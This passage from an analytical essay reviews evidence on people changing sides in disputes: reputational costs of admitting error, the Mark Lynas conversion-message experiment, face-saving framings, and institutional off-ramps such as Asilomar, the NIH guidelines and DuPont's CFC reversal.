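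Accounts from people who never converted are also missing, so a feature that all the converts share may not explain why they changed. Suppose 1,000 campaigners read the research on their subject and ten change sides. All ten could truthfully report that reading the research changed their minds, but someone who interviewed only them wouldn't learn that 990 others had read it and stayed. Similarly, in New Zealand, Colquhoun's superiors knew about the puzzling figures before he did and went on supporting fluoridation. The converts' accounts can suggest what might help people change sides, but only a comparison with those who stayed could show whether it does.

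People also disagree about how much the converts mattered to their old side. Lynas said he had helped start the movement against GM crops, but the article GMWatch republished describes him as a Briton who "at least once took direct action" against a trial crop. Bridenbaugh was a middle manager according to Time and "a top manager" according to the Committee to Bridge the Gap. Martin says that Colquhoun had not been a very prominent supporter of fluoridation, though Colquhoun had just become chairman of a national committee to promote it. A convert's new side has a motive to exaggerate his importance, and his old side has a motive to play it down.

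A conversion is weak evidence of which side is right. Horowitz calls Colquhoun one of the "born-again antifluoridationists" and points out that having once been an advocate does not validate his judgement. The same applies to Lynas and Muller, who moved towards the majority. In Bayesian terms, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the conversion would be if the new view were true than if it were false. General Electric noted in 1976 that hundreds of people in the industry were convinced that reactors could operate safely. Among so many, a few engineers might well resign over safety even if the reactors were safe, so the resignations should barely change anyone's confidence in reactor safety. A conversion that requires personal sacrifice is better evidence that the convert is sincere, but Bridenbaugh and Monbiot both seem to have been sincere and reached opposite conclusions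 about nuclear power.

A convert's specific claims deserve more attention than the conversion because other people can test them. Bridenbaugh claimed that the Mark 1 containment might not withstand certain forces, and General Electric later strengthened it to withstand them. The change supports his view of the containment regardless of his resignation.

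## What does it cost to change sides, and do converts persuade anyone?

People who change sides may lose their peers' confidence in their judgement, and their faction may cut them off from friends, work and a platform. Researchers have measured the first loss much better than the second, mostly by studying scientists whose published findings turn out to be wrong.

### How scientists judge colleagues who admit an error

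In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a finding. Some imagined the finding was their own, and others imagined it was someone else's. In about half of the scenarios, the original scientist then wrote online that "it looks like I was wrong". In the rest, the scientist insisted that the effect was real.

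The participants then answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether people would suspect the scientist of using questionable methods or avoid collaborating with them. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means a worse reputation.

| Whose finding failed | Scientist admitted the error | Scientist stood by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |
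| Someone else's | 2.09 | 2.38 |

Fetterman and Sassenberg found that people judged others less harshly for admitting an error than for denying it, but didn't expect an admission to help their own reputation. People also expected to be judged much more harshly than they judged others. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage to their reputations.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the two groups answered different questions. Those imagining their own failure rated what "other scientists" would think, while the rest gave their own views. People may believe they are more forgiving than they are, in which case some of the fear is justified. The comparison between admitting and denying doesn't have this problem, since both groups of judges answered the same questions. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and many participants came from Twitter,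 where supporters of repeating old experiments may have been especially active.

In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) also surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 researchers. They found that a scientist's reputation depended more on how they pursued knowledge and responded to new evidence than on whether their original result was true.

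Being wrong still hurts a scientist's reputation. Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, had working adults and students read a news article about a psychologist whose finding another team had either reproduced or failed to reproduce. Both the adults and the students thought much less of the psychologist after a failure. But once a finding has failed, the scientist can only choose whether to admit the error or deny it, and on the evidence so far admitting it is no worse and probably better.

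### Why so few researchers say so

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney said she no longer believed in the effects of the "power poses" she had helped make famous. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. The organisers invited psychologists to publish statements disowning one of their own main findings because of mistakes they took responsibility for.

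Public comments on the project were overwhelmingly positive, but according to Social Science Space (2021), "barely anybody" sent in a statement. The organisers asked repeatedly and collected 13 in more than a year, two of them from organisers. In one, Julia Strand explained that a programming error had slowed people's responses in one half of her experiment and produced the whole effect. In another, about a paper that other researchers had cited 740 times, Simine Vazire wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported and picked the results that best fitted her story.

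The project also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 researchers from various fields completed. Of these, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. Only 17% of the cases they described were public. Even then, the researcher had usually mentioned the problem somewhere with no direct link to the original paper, such as a conference talk or a social media post. The others gave these reasons for keeping quiet, and could give more than one:

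| Reason for not saying so publicly | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention anyway | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to explain it | 25% |
| Worried about how people would see it | 24% |

Worry about reputation was the least common reason for staying silent, though people may find it easier to admit to uncertainty than to fear, even anonymously. The reasons suggest that many researchers say nothing because speaking up takes effort and seems to achieve little. The one in three who worried about their co-authors had a smaller version of the problem campaigners face, since their admission would also have exposed people they had worked with.

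The survey probably attracted people who already had doubts about their work, so 44% may be too high for researchers in general. About 12% of respondents (38 people) had lost confidence because of a mistake for which they took responsibility, which is the kind of case the project had asked for. If errors are this common, admitting one is weak evidence that a researcher is more careless than colleagues who have said nothing.

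### What happens after a retraction

Journals sometimes retract a paper, or formally withdraw it, in some cases at the author's request. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared faculty members who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by an average of 10% relative to the second group's.

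The economists' Bayesian interpretation was that other scientists took the retraction as a sign that the earlier work had been mediocre too. They also found that eminent scientists were penalized more than lesser-known ones when the retraction was for fraud or misconduct, but not when it was for an honest mistake.

The 10% is an average over both causes, so it doesn't measure the effect of an honest admission alone. Many retractions follow an investigation, and the public tends to associate all retractions with fraud. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, two contributors to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, requested a retraction themselves after a colleague who was using their data questioned their analysis. A reader who sees only the word "retracted" could easily assume they had cheated.

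A 10% fall in citations hurts a scientist's career but seldom ends it. A campaigner who disowns a central claim could lose more, because a campaigner may be known for only one position, while a scientist usually has other findings to fall back on.

### What a faction can take away

Scientists who disown a finding usually keep their jobs and colleagues, but a campaigner who leaves a faction may lose friends, income and an audience within a few weeks. The participants who judged scientists in Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment had no stake in the imaginary finding, whereas a campaigner's former allies may see a conversion as a betrayal that will help their opponents.

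Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, in which people conceded a short argument in front of others. Onlookers thought less of those who conceded, but the person who had persuaded them thought better of them. Those who conceded had put up little resistance, so they may have seemed weak-willed as well as wrong. Still, a convert can expect a similar reaction, with a warmer welcome from the winning side than from others.

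The evidence on whether converts lose friends and income is mostly testimony from people like those in the previous section. Their accounts are believable, but we can't tell from a handful of famous cases what a typical convert loses, and people who expected to lose everything may never have converted.

Converts can also gain from changing sides. The General Electric engineers became famous, and Monbiot gained readers. A famous writer can take an audience along, but a junior employee of a campaign group probably can't. Measuring these effects properly would mean comparing the incomes, speaking invitations and friendships of campaigners who left with those of similar campaigners who stayed, over time.

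People deciding whether to change sides have to guess at the consequences, and they may guess wrong. Fetterman and Sassenberg's results give scientists some reason to think their fears are exaggerated. The results are less reassuring for campaigners, because former allies have often reacted as badly as a campaigner might fear.

### An experiment with Mark Lynas's speech

Converts may accept these consequences partly because they hope to bring others with them. They usually try to do so through a conversion message, a public statement of their old view, their new view and sometimes their reasons for changing. Puritan churches required prospective members to tell the congregation how they had been transformed. In a 1964 advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson, an actor explained why he was abandoning the Republicans.

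Both examples come from Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, a 2019 experiment on whether such messages work. In 2017 the researchers showed 727 American adults one of three clips from Lynas's Oxford speech:

1. In the advocacy clip (1 minute 30 seconds), Lynas said that GM crops need less insecticide, bring billions of dollars in benefits to farmers in poor countries, are popular enough for farmers to pirate them, and are safer and more precise than conventional breeding.
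2. In the short conversion clip (1 minute 23 seconds), he said that he used to believe the opposite on each of these points, called those beliefs myths, and gave his current view.
3. In the long conversion clip (3 minutes 15 seconds), he also explained how he had come to see his campaign as unscientific and had then read the research.

Viewers then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban. They also rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of each argument. The table shows how the two conversion clips compared with the advocacy clip.

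| | Short conversion clip | Long conversion clip |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the arguments (7-point scale) | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Credibility of Lynas (7-point scale) | +0.02 | +0.13 |

The same arguments seemed stronger to viewers when Lynas presented them as corrections of his own mistakes, but he didn't seem clearly more honest or expert. Only the differences in perceived argument strength were statistically significant. The explanation in the long clip made no measurable difference.

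### Did the clips change anyone's attitude to GM food?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a press release about the study, quotes Lyons as saying that the conversion message gave people "a more favorable attitude toward GM foods". The paper supports this less directly than it sounds. It estimates how much the clips changed attitudes by way of argument strength, in two steps:

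1. The conversion clips raised the perceived strength of the arguments by 0.28 points.
2. Viewers who rated the arguments one point stronger scored 0.53 higher on the attitude scale.

Multiplying the two gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.15. But the clips could also have affected attitudes in other ways, and the estimates for those other effects were slightly negative. Adding them to the indirect effect gives a total of about 0.08 for the short clip and 0.13 for the long one, though the paper doesn't report or test these totals. They are small, enough to move a person from 50th to about 54th or 57th in a line of 100. With about 200 viewers per clip in this analysis, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way, so the true effect of either clip could be zero.

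The second step also assumes that strong arguments improved people's attitudes, but people's attitudes could instead have affected how strong they found the arguments. The researchers chose at random who saw which clip, but not who found the arguments strong. Someone who already liked GM food would probably rate arguments for it highly, and viewers reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments. The two measures also overlap, because one question about argument strength asked whether the argument had helped the viewer feel confident about GM crops.

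It isn't clear that conversion made the arguments seem stronger. Both conversion clips raised and answered four common worries about GM crops, while the advocacy clip only listed benefits. Earlier research had found that messages which raise and rebut objections are more persuasive than one-sided ones. The experiment had no comparison clip in which a speaker who had always supported GM crops rebutted the same worries.

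The audience was also an easy one. Only 19% of participants considered GM food very or extremely important, and 8% said they knew a lot about it. Self-described environmentalists responded to the arguments much as others did, but describing yourself that way in a survey takes far less commitment than campaigning against GM crops. Nobody checked whether any change lasted. Lyons and colleagues expect, on theoretical grounds, that it will last because participants had apparently thought about the arguments.

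They tested only one speaker, who had moved towards the scientific consensus. They warn that people could also use conversion messages to spread false beliefs. Colquhoun's essay on why he turned against fluoridation has the same structure as Lynas's speech, and an experiment using it would show whether conversion messages can also move people away from the consensus.

### Does a costly admission make a speaker more trustworthy?

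The finding about credibility contradicts an older and more intuitive view, that audiences trust converts more because they have to give something up to change sides. Lyons and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Dutton in which "maverick" speakers had given up a comfortable position on principle. Audiences trusted them more than speakers who repeated their organisation's official line, and were more persuaded by them. In 1975 Levine and Valle found that people thought better of a reformed alcoholic who warned against drink than of a lifelong teetotaller. However, the reformed alcoholic may have seemed credible because he knew the subject, not because he had sacrificed anything.

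Reich and Tormala argued in 2013 that contradicting your earlier opinion makes you more persuasive if the audience thinks you changed it because you learned something or thought harder. Lyons and colleagues also tested this by asking viewers whether Lynas had gathered new information, how thoughtful he was and whether others had manipulated him. The conversion clips made no clear difference to the answers.

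The Lynas experiment is too weak a test to overturn the older view. Among those who saw only the advocacy clip, 54% said Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% of those who saw a conversion clip. Many in the comparison group therefore already thought of him as a convert, which would hide part of any gain in credibility. The estimate for the long clip is also imprecise, and the true gain could be as high as 0.35 points, more than the gain in argument strength.

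The clips also gave viewers little reason to think that Lynas had lost anything by changing sides. Viewers saw a published author speaking to a farming conference and heard nothing about lost friends or income, whereas Dutton's mavericks had visibly given something up. A sacrifice can only show sincerity if the audience knows about it, and someone who suspects, as John Hawks did, that Lynas profited from his conversion has no reason to find him more sincere.

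## Which framings let someone change position without losing face?

Converts can sometimes limit their losses by how they explain the change. A face-saving framing is an explanation that lets them keep their face, meaning the standing they claim in front of others and can lose by visibly backing down. The sociologist Erving Goffman analysed face in a 1955 essay, "On Face-Work". Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, which reprints it, observes that people who take a stance in front of others tend to get stuck with it, because the others plan their own behaviour around it. When someone does lose face, four steps usually repair the damage:

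1. Challenge: someone points out the offence.
2. Offering: the offender gives an excuse, makes amends or does some kind of penance.
3. Acceptance: the offended people say that this is enough.
4. Thanks: the offender shows gratitude.

People usually excuse an offence by saying that it was an accident, that circumstances forced it, or that someone else ordered it. Sometimes the offended person supplies the excuse. For someone who changes sides, the hardest step is getting an excuse accepted, because former allies may regard the change of position itself as the offence and consider it inexcusable.

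Goffman's earlier essay *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) is about people who have already lost. It starts with the victims of confidence tricksters, who lose their money and their belief that they are shrewd, and may be angry enough to go to the police. One of the gang therefore stays behind to talk the victim into accepting the loss quietly. Goffman thought bosses, doctors and restaurant hostesses often do a similar job. They may offer the loser a different role, a second chance, or time to get used to the loss before it is certain. An employer may let someone resign and pretend it was their own choice. People who refuse such consolation may complain to the authorities, stay on without enthusiasm, or leave and found a rival group.

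### Humiliation and mediation

In 1968 Bert Brown published an experiment in which a confederate repeatedly took advantage of people in a bargaining game. An audience told some of them they had looked foolish and weak, and told others they had looked good. *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971) reports that the humiliated people retaliated more often and more severely, even though it meant giving up some of their own winnings.

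Johnson's own experiment tested whether people would give in to a threat. Twenty male students each raced an opponent across a map towards a goal worth 3,000 points. The opponent, secretly working for Johnson, threatened to fine the student the same amount if he went there. When a man recorded the moves on a large wall map, nine of the ten students gave in at once. When an attractive woman recorded them, only two of ten gave in at once, four gave in later and four never did.

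Johnson thought the students watched by the woman had stopped seeing the game as a contest for money and started seeing the threat as a personal attack. He recommended making threats in private. The experiment was tiny, and the men may have been showing off to the woman more than avoiding humiliation. But the result fits Brown's, and both suggest that publicly demanding a retraction from a campaigner could make them less likely to give one.

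A third party can make it easier to give way. In *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970), 96 students bargained with each other. When a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two positions, the students made substantial concessions. They also felt less weak for conceding, especially if they had been torn about it.

Johnson and Tullar (1972), in *Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior*, found that bargainers with a lot of face at stake were more conciliatory when they expected no third party to step in. Someone who expects a mediator may prefer to wait and let the mediator propose the concession. If so, a mediator could be most useful when neither side expected one.

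### Politicians who back down

Experiments have tested how the public judges political leaders' explanations for changing position. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to use force and then didn't, unless he said that new information had changed his mind. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, extended this work with a survey of 2,226 Americans. They all read about a country that had invaded its neighbour, and the president either kept his word or broke it. The table shows how many people approved.

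| What the president did | Gave no new reason | Had new information |
|---|---|---|
| Said he would stay out and did | 51% | not tested |
| Threatened to fight and did | 53% | not tested |
| Threatened to fight but stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Said he would stay out but fought | 41% | 51% |

In Levy and colleagues' study, a president who backed down because of new information was more popular than one who had never gone in. Levendusky and Horowitz found a similar difference, 39% against 33%, but it could easily be due to chance. In both studies, the president cited new information and military experts agreed with the decision. When Levy and colleagues tested these two factors separately in a follow-up survey, each helped, and the information helped slightly more.

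Levy and colleagues' experiment probably makes citing new information look more effective than it is in practice. They told people as a fact that the president had received new information, so nobody had reason to suspect an excuse. When a campaigner gives the same explanation, former allies can answer that the information is wrong or isn't new.

Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, compared explanations for ordinary changes of policy. In one experiment, 1,078 Americans read about a member of Congress who had changed position on patent reform. Without an explanation, the member's ratings fell by 0.40 standard deviations, equivalent to dropping from 50th to about 66th place among 100 people. Citing new information recovered nearly all of the loss, and citing personal conscience recovered more than half. Ratings also fell by 0.28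 standard deviations when the member was accused of switching but cleared by fact-checkers.

The other experiment, with 1,550 people, was about immigration. A candidate who explained the switch by appealing to fairness lost about half as much as one who gave no explanation. A candidate who mentioned an argument on each side, and said which had been more convincing, lost nearly as much as one who gave no explanation. Robison suspects that listeners seized on whichever argument they already agreed with. The gap between the two explanations was small enough to be chance, but explaining a change of mind by describing how you weighed the evidence may do little to reduce the loss.

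There was little sign that explanations worked by improving people's opinion of the politician's motives. In the immigration experiment, people who heard an explanation were slightly more likely to suspect political motives.

An explanation that satisfies one audience may not satisfy another. *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* found that leaders could reduce the damage to their reputation among their own public, but generally not abroad. Someone who changes sides also has at least two audiences, former allies and former opponents, and the experiments don't show which is more like a leader's own public.

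### Six framings

People who change position in public tend to use one of six framings, or a mixture of them.

The simplest framing is that the facts changed. Hillary Clinton attributed some of her policy changes to "new information", the explanation that did best in the experiments.

People can also say that their values haven't changed but the evidence now supports a different position, as Lynas did when he said he hoped to become a better environmentalist. Senator Rob Portman appealed to biblical values of equality when he endorsed same-sex marriage. Some evidence suggests such appeals work. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked people in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan, and their results suggest that leaders could make backing down more acceptable by invoking China's identity as a peaceful country.

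"I was right for the time" suits people who had to give advice before the evidence was in. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the American health official Anthony Fauci advised the public against wearing masks. After the advice changed, he said he didn't regret it because it had been correct when health workers were short of masks. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may hear a promise to stay out of a war as "for now", which would explain why participants in their experiment punished presidents less for breaking it. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2021, the president lost no support for breaking that promise, according to *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022).

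A person can also say that they changed position because a trusted third party asked them to. Goffman quotes a description of neighbours in China settling other people's quarrels when neither side could approach the other first without losing face. In Quek and Johnston's survey, United Nations mediation made backing down more acceptable. *To War or Not to War*, a Japanese survey about a disputed island, found that both UN mediation and international arbitration had this effect.

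Calling the new position a trial lets people adopt it without fully committing to it. Before the 2002 election, Annika Billström promised that Stockholm would have no congestion charge. As mayor, she introduced one in 2006 for a seven-month trial, followed by a referendum. The city's voters narrowly backed the charge but voted her party out of power the same day.

Finally, people can say that the question has changed. In 2004 the presidential candidate John Kerry defended his record on war funding by saying, "I actually did vote for the $87 billion before I voted against it." He didn't explain that he had voted on two different proposals, one of which would have paid for the spending by reversing tax cuts, and the sentence became a famous example of flip-flopping.

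| Framing | Who can use it | What the speaker admits | What listeners may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts changed | Someone who can name evidence that came out after they took the old position | The old position is now wrong | Whether there was already good evidence against it |
| Same values, different evidence | Someone whose allies share a value broader than the position | A mistake about the facts | Whether loyalty had shaped the old view |
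| Right for the time | Officials and advisers who had to decide early | The old advice is out of date | Whether critics were right at the time |
| A third party asked | Someone who can name a person or body that both sides trust | Only a willingness to give way | Whether the speaker's beliefs changed |
| This is a trial | Someone who controls a policy or project | Some uncertainty | Whether the speaker has already decided |
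| The question has changed | Someone facing options that really are different | The old answer doesn't fit the new question | Whether the old answer was ever right |

The last three framings suit decisions better than beliefs. A scientist who disowns a finding can't easily use them, because the finding was either sound or it wasn't. But a town councillor who has always opposed fluoridation could vote for a two-year trial without saying whether fluoride is safe.

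Opponents can also help. *Untying Hands* (2021) reports experiments in which one country made backing down less damaging for another country's leader, for instance by offering reassurance. Counter-threats also worked, perhaps because they gave the other side a good reason to stop. But Quek and Johnston found that American military threats may make the Chinese public more hostile, so reassurance seems safer. In a technical dispute, opponents could say that the old position was reasonable when the person took it, if they believe it was.

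### Two techniques for persuaders

Psychologists have also looked for ways to make people feel less threatened before they hear unwelcome evidence. In one method, self-affirmation, a person writes about something they value that is unrelated to the dispute, such as friendship. The idea is that people who feel secure about themselves in general can more easily accept being wrong about one thing.

In experiments by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues in 2007, people who had first affirmed their own worth relied less on their politics when judging a report critical of American foreign policy, and made more concessions when negotiating over abortion policy. But this happened only when the experimenters had made people think about their identity or convictions. When the experimenters emphasised compromise instead, negotiators who had affirmed themselves became less willing to compromise.

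Later evidence is discouraging. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Lyons, Farhart and colleagues reported a series of studies by separate research teams, who consistently found little effect. The teams used different versions of the exercise and measured different outcomes, including policy views and factual beliefs. Self-affirmation might still help in some narrow situation, but there isn't much reason to expect a writing exercise to change a campaigner's position.

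The other technique, moral reframing, means arguing from the listener's moral values instead of your own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2015 that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument was that the armed forces give poor people and minorities a chance to get ahead. People rarely argued this way unprompted, even when trying to persuade the other side.

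Moral reframing seems more useful here, because it lets people tell their friends that their values haven't changed. Lynas applied something like it to himself when he judged GM crops by the scientific standards he had demanded of climate sceptics. But Feinberg and Willer studied ordinary people's political opinions rather than technical disputes. Appealing to a listener's values can make a conclusion easier to accept, but it gives no evidence about whether fluoride weakens bones. A persuader who doesn't hold those values may also seem manipulative if the listener finds out.

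### Does saving face hide the mistake?

Goffman observed that victims of confidence tricks often keep quiet to save face, which leaves the next victim without a warning. Face-saving explanations can do similar harm. If a campaigner who ignored good evidence says that the facts changed, allies who ignored the same evidence have no reason to examine their own reasoning. Critics who were right years earlier get no credit, so the public doesn't learn whose warnings to take more seriously next time.

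The usual objection to expecting a full confession is that people may be unwilling to make one, and few psychologists did when the Loss-of-Confidence Project asked. If confessing is the only respectable way to change position, most people will say nothing, and others will learn even less than they would from a face-saving explanation.

Whether softer explanations are worth accepting depends on how many full confessions they would replace. Suppose that 100 campaigners have privately changed their minds. If people accept only a full confession, perhaps five confess and the rest stay silent. If people also accept softer explanations, perhaps three confess and 30 give a softer account. The public then loses two full accounts and gains 30 partial ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but if the real ones are similar, softer explanations are worth accepting.

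That holds only if the softer accounts are true. A false one can be worse than saying nothing, because it misleads people about when the evidence changed and who had understood it. Admitting an error may also hurt someone's reputation less than people expect, as Fetterman and Sassenberg's results suggest for scientists.

Much of the conflict disappears if people who change sides separate the mistake from the blame. Others mainly need to know which claim the person has withdrawn, what evidence changed their mind and when that evidence became available. They don't need an apology. The most popular framing, "the facts changed", is accurate if the evidence came out after the person took the old position. If the evidence was already available, "I hadn't read it" is more accurate and only a little more embarrassing. When Julia Strand disclosed the programming error in her experiment, she told other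 researchers what to look for in their own programs without having to call herself a bad scientist.

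## Which institutions give people a way out?

People can explain a change of position more easily when an institution has already given them an occasion for it. An off-ramp is a rule, procedure or resource that makes it easier to leave a position. Four kinds have a documented history: a temporary halt followed by a review, a promise to respect an outside assessment, a correction made without accusing anyone, and a bet with terms fixed in advance.

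### A halt with a review date

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg dropped that part of the plan. By 1973 two other Californian researchers had made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA. Berg began getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

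In a 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They asked the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's biomedical research, to consider guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to review the issue, but set no date for the halt to end.

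About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the second day James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter calling for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, said the halt should end. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

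The evidence had changed very little. In *Dangers in the lab?*, Watson recalled telling the meeting that nobody should regulate a risk without a quantitative estimate of it, because the benefits were obvious. He had apparently changed his mind about the burden of proof, since the letter he signed had treated ignorance as a reason to wait. He had also been less relaxed about safety at a meeting in 1973, when a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be worth accepting to control cancer. Watson objected that the victims might have nothing to do with the research.

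Watson later called the halt "a silly emotional response" and thought himself a "jackass" for having signed. He was willing to say bluntly that he had been wrong, so he didn't need an institution to give him a way out. Other signatories retreated more slowly, and the Asilomar agreement made that easier. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) sorted experiments into four classes of risk, each with its own precautions. They called the classes interim and said that protection "should be greater at the beginning", so a scientist who later argued for looser rules was still following the agreement.

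### How the rules loosened

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, lists most of the steps in this table. K-12 is the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80% of the studies.

| Date | What the NIH did |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | Issued guidelines with four levels of containment, the strictest requiring airlocks and showers |
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others |
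| January 1980 | Relaxed the precautions for many K-12 experiments |
| November 1980 | Relaxed precautions further and simplified the paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exempted K-12 research |
| April 1982 | Revised the guidelines again but kept them compulsory for institutions it funded |

David Baltimore, who had signed the letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory.

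Berg had already revised his view by then. When a television interviewer asked him in 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do." In 1978 he drafted a revision of his letter, saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm and that the past four years had "strikingly altered our assessment". He never published it, because the political pressure was already easing. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) conceded that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were correct, by the overwhelming assessment, but they still defended the early caution.

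The evidence was so clear that these scientists might have retreated under any rules, but the rules affected whether there was any evidence. The experiments people feared were the ones that could show whether the fear was justified. Under a permanent ban, nobody would have done them, much as nobody tests the better treatment in Zollman's model once every doctor has abandoned it. Because the work continued behind containment, researchers could find out that most of it was harmless.

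The 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines failed to give people a way out for two and a half years because they promised frequent revision without saying how to carry it out. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" until January 1979. The revision took two years of drafting and public hearings, while opponents sued and members of Congress introduced a dozen bills.

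The 1979 version of the NIH guidelines included a procedure for revising them. Anyone could propose a change, which had to appear in the government's official journal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met. The committee then discussed it in public, and the director decided. The NIH made no revisions in the 30 months before this procedure took effect and three in the 30 months after. Evidence of safety was also accumulating, so the procedure doesn't fully explain the increase.

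### Did the scientists keep the decision to themselves?

Berg chose whom to invite to Asilomar, and nearly all were molecular biologists. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter saying that decisions about recombinant DNA research "must not be made without public participation". Biologists wrote the letter, but the conference never formally discussed it. Alexander Capron, a law professor who spoke there, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments" because that was a decision for society.

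The organisers also kept the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and Singer say the omission was deliberate, because time was short and the applications were still speculative. But for some opponents, ethics was the main issue. The biologist Ethan Signer said in 1977 that the question was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Evidence that laboratories were safe gave people like him no reason to change sides.

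Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a different arrangement in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The city council imposed a three-month halt and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and held a debate between David Baltimore and a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. On the board's recommendation, the city let the work proceed and in effect made the NIH guidelines local law.

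After hearing both sides, a lay board settled on much the same rules as the scientists. This suggests that the public could have been included without stopping the research, though it doesn't answer the complaint that Asilomar shut the public out. The NIH's advisory committee also became broader in December 1978, when it gained 14 members, six of them non-biologists.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

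An organisation can also promise in advance to act on what outsiders find. In 1974 two scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. DuPont, a major CFC producer, acknowledged in a position statement that less ozone would let through more ultraviolet light, which could cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1975 the company promised to stop making CFCs if their use posed a threat to health.

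In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the company stood by its promise but that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace's critical case study, *Du Pont*, quotes the letter. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, announced that the Northern Hemisphere had lost 1.7% to 3% of its ozone. DuPont reversed its decision three weeks after Heckert's letter, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

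The rival explanation is that DuPont had come to expect more profit from substitutes. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments had agreed to restrict CFCs, so customers would soon need replacements. DuPont had also taken a businesslike view of regulation for years. According to *The CFC Ban and DuPont's Regulatory Strategy* (1997), the company's chairman in the 1970s thought that resisting environmental laws was counterproductive and that industry should help governments design them.

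The timing counts against profit as the whole explanation. The Montreal Protocol was already months old when Heckert refused, and the prospects for substitutes probably didn't change much in the next three weeks, but the published evidence did. DuPont's later behaviour also doesn't suggest that it had a lucrative replacement ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that DuPont had set no timetable, while makers of foam food packaging were promising to switch by the end of the year. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. A company ready to sell substitutes would have had less reason to resist a deadline more than six years away.

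Evidence alone doesn't explain the decision either. By October 1987 an expedition had found that chlorine chemicals were the main cause of ozone loss over Antarctica, but DuPont still refused to act the following March. The panel's report most likely determined when DuPont acted, while the treaty and the prospect of substitutes made acting affordable. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case, also credits a combination of science, innovation and cooperation with governments. Comparing DuPont's internal profit forecasts from before and after the report would be a better test of this explanation.

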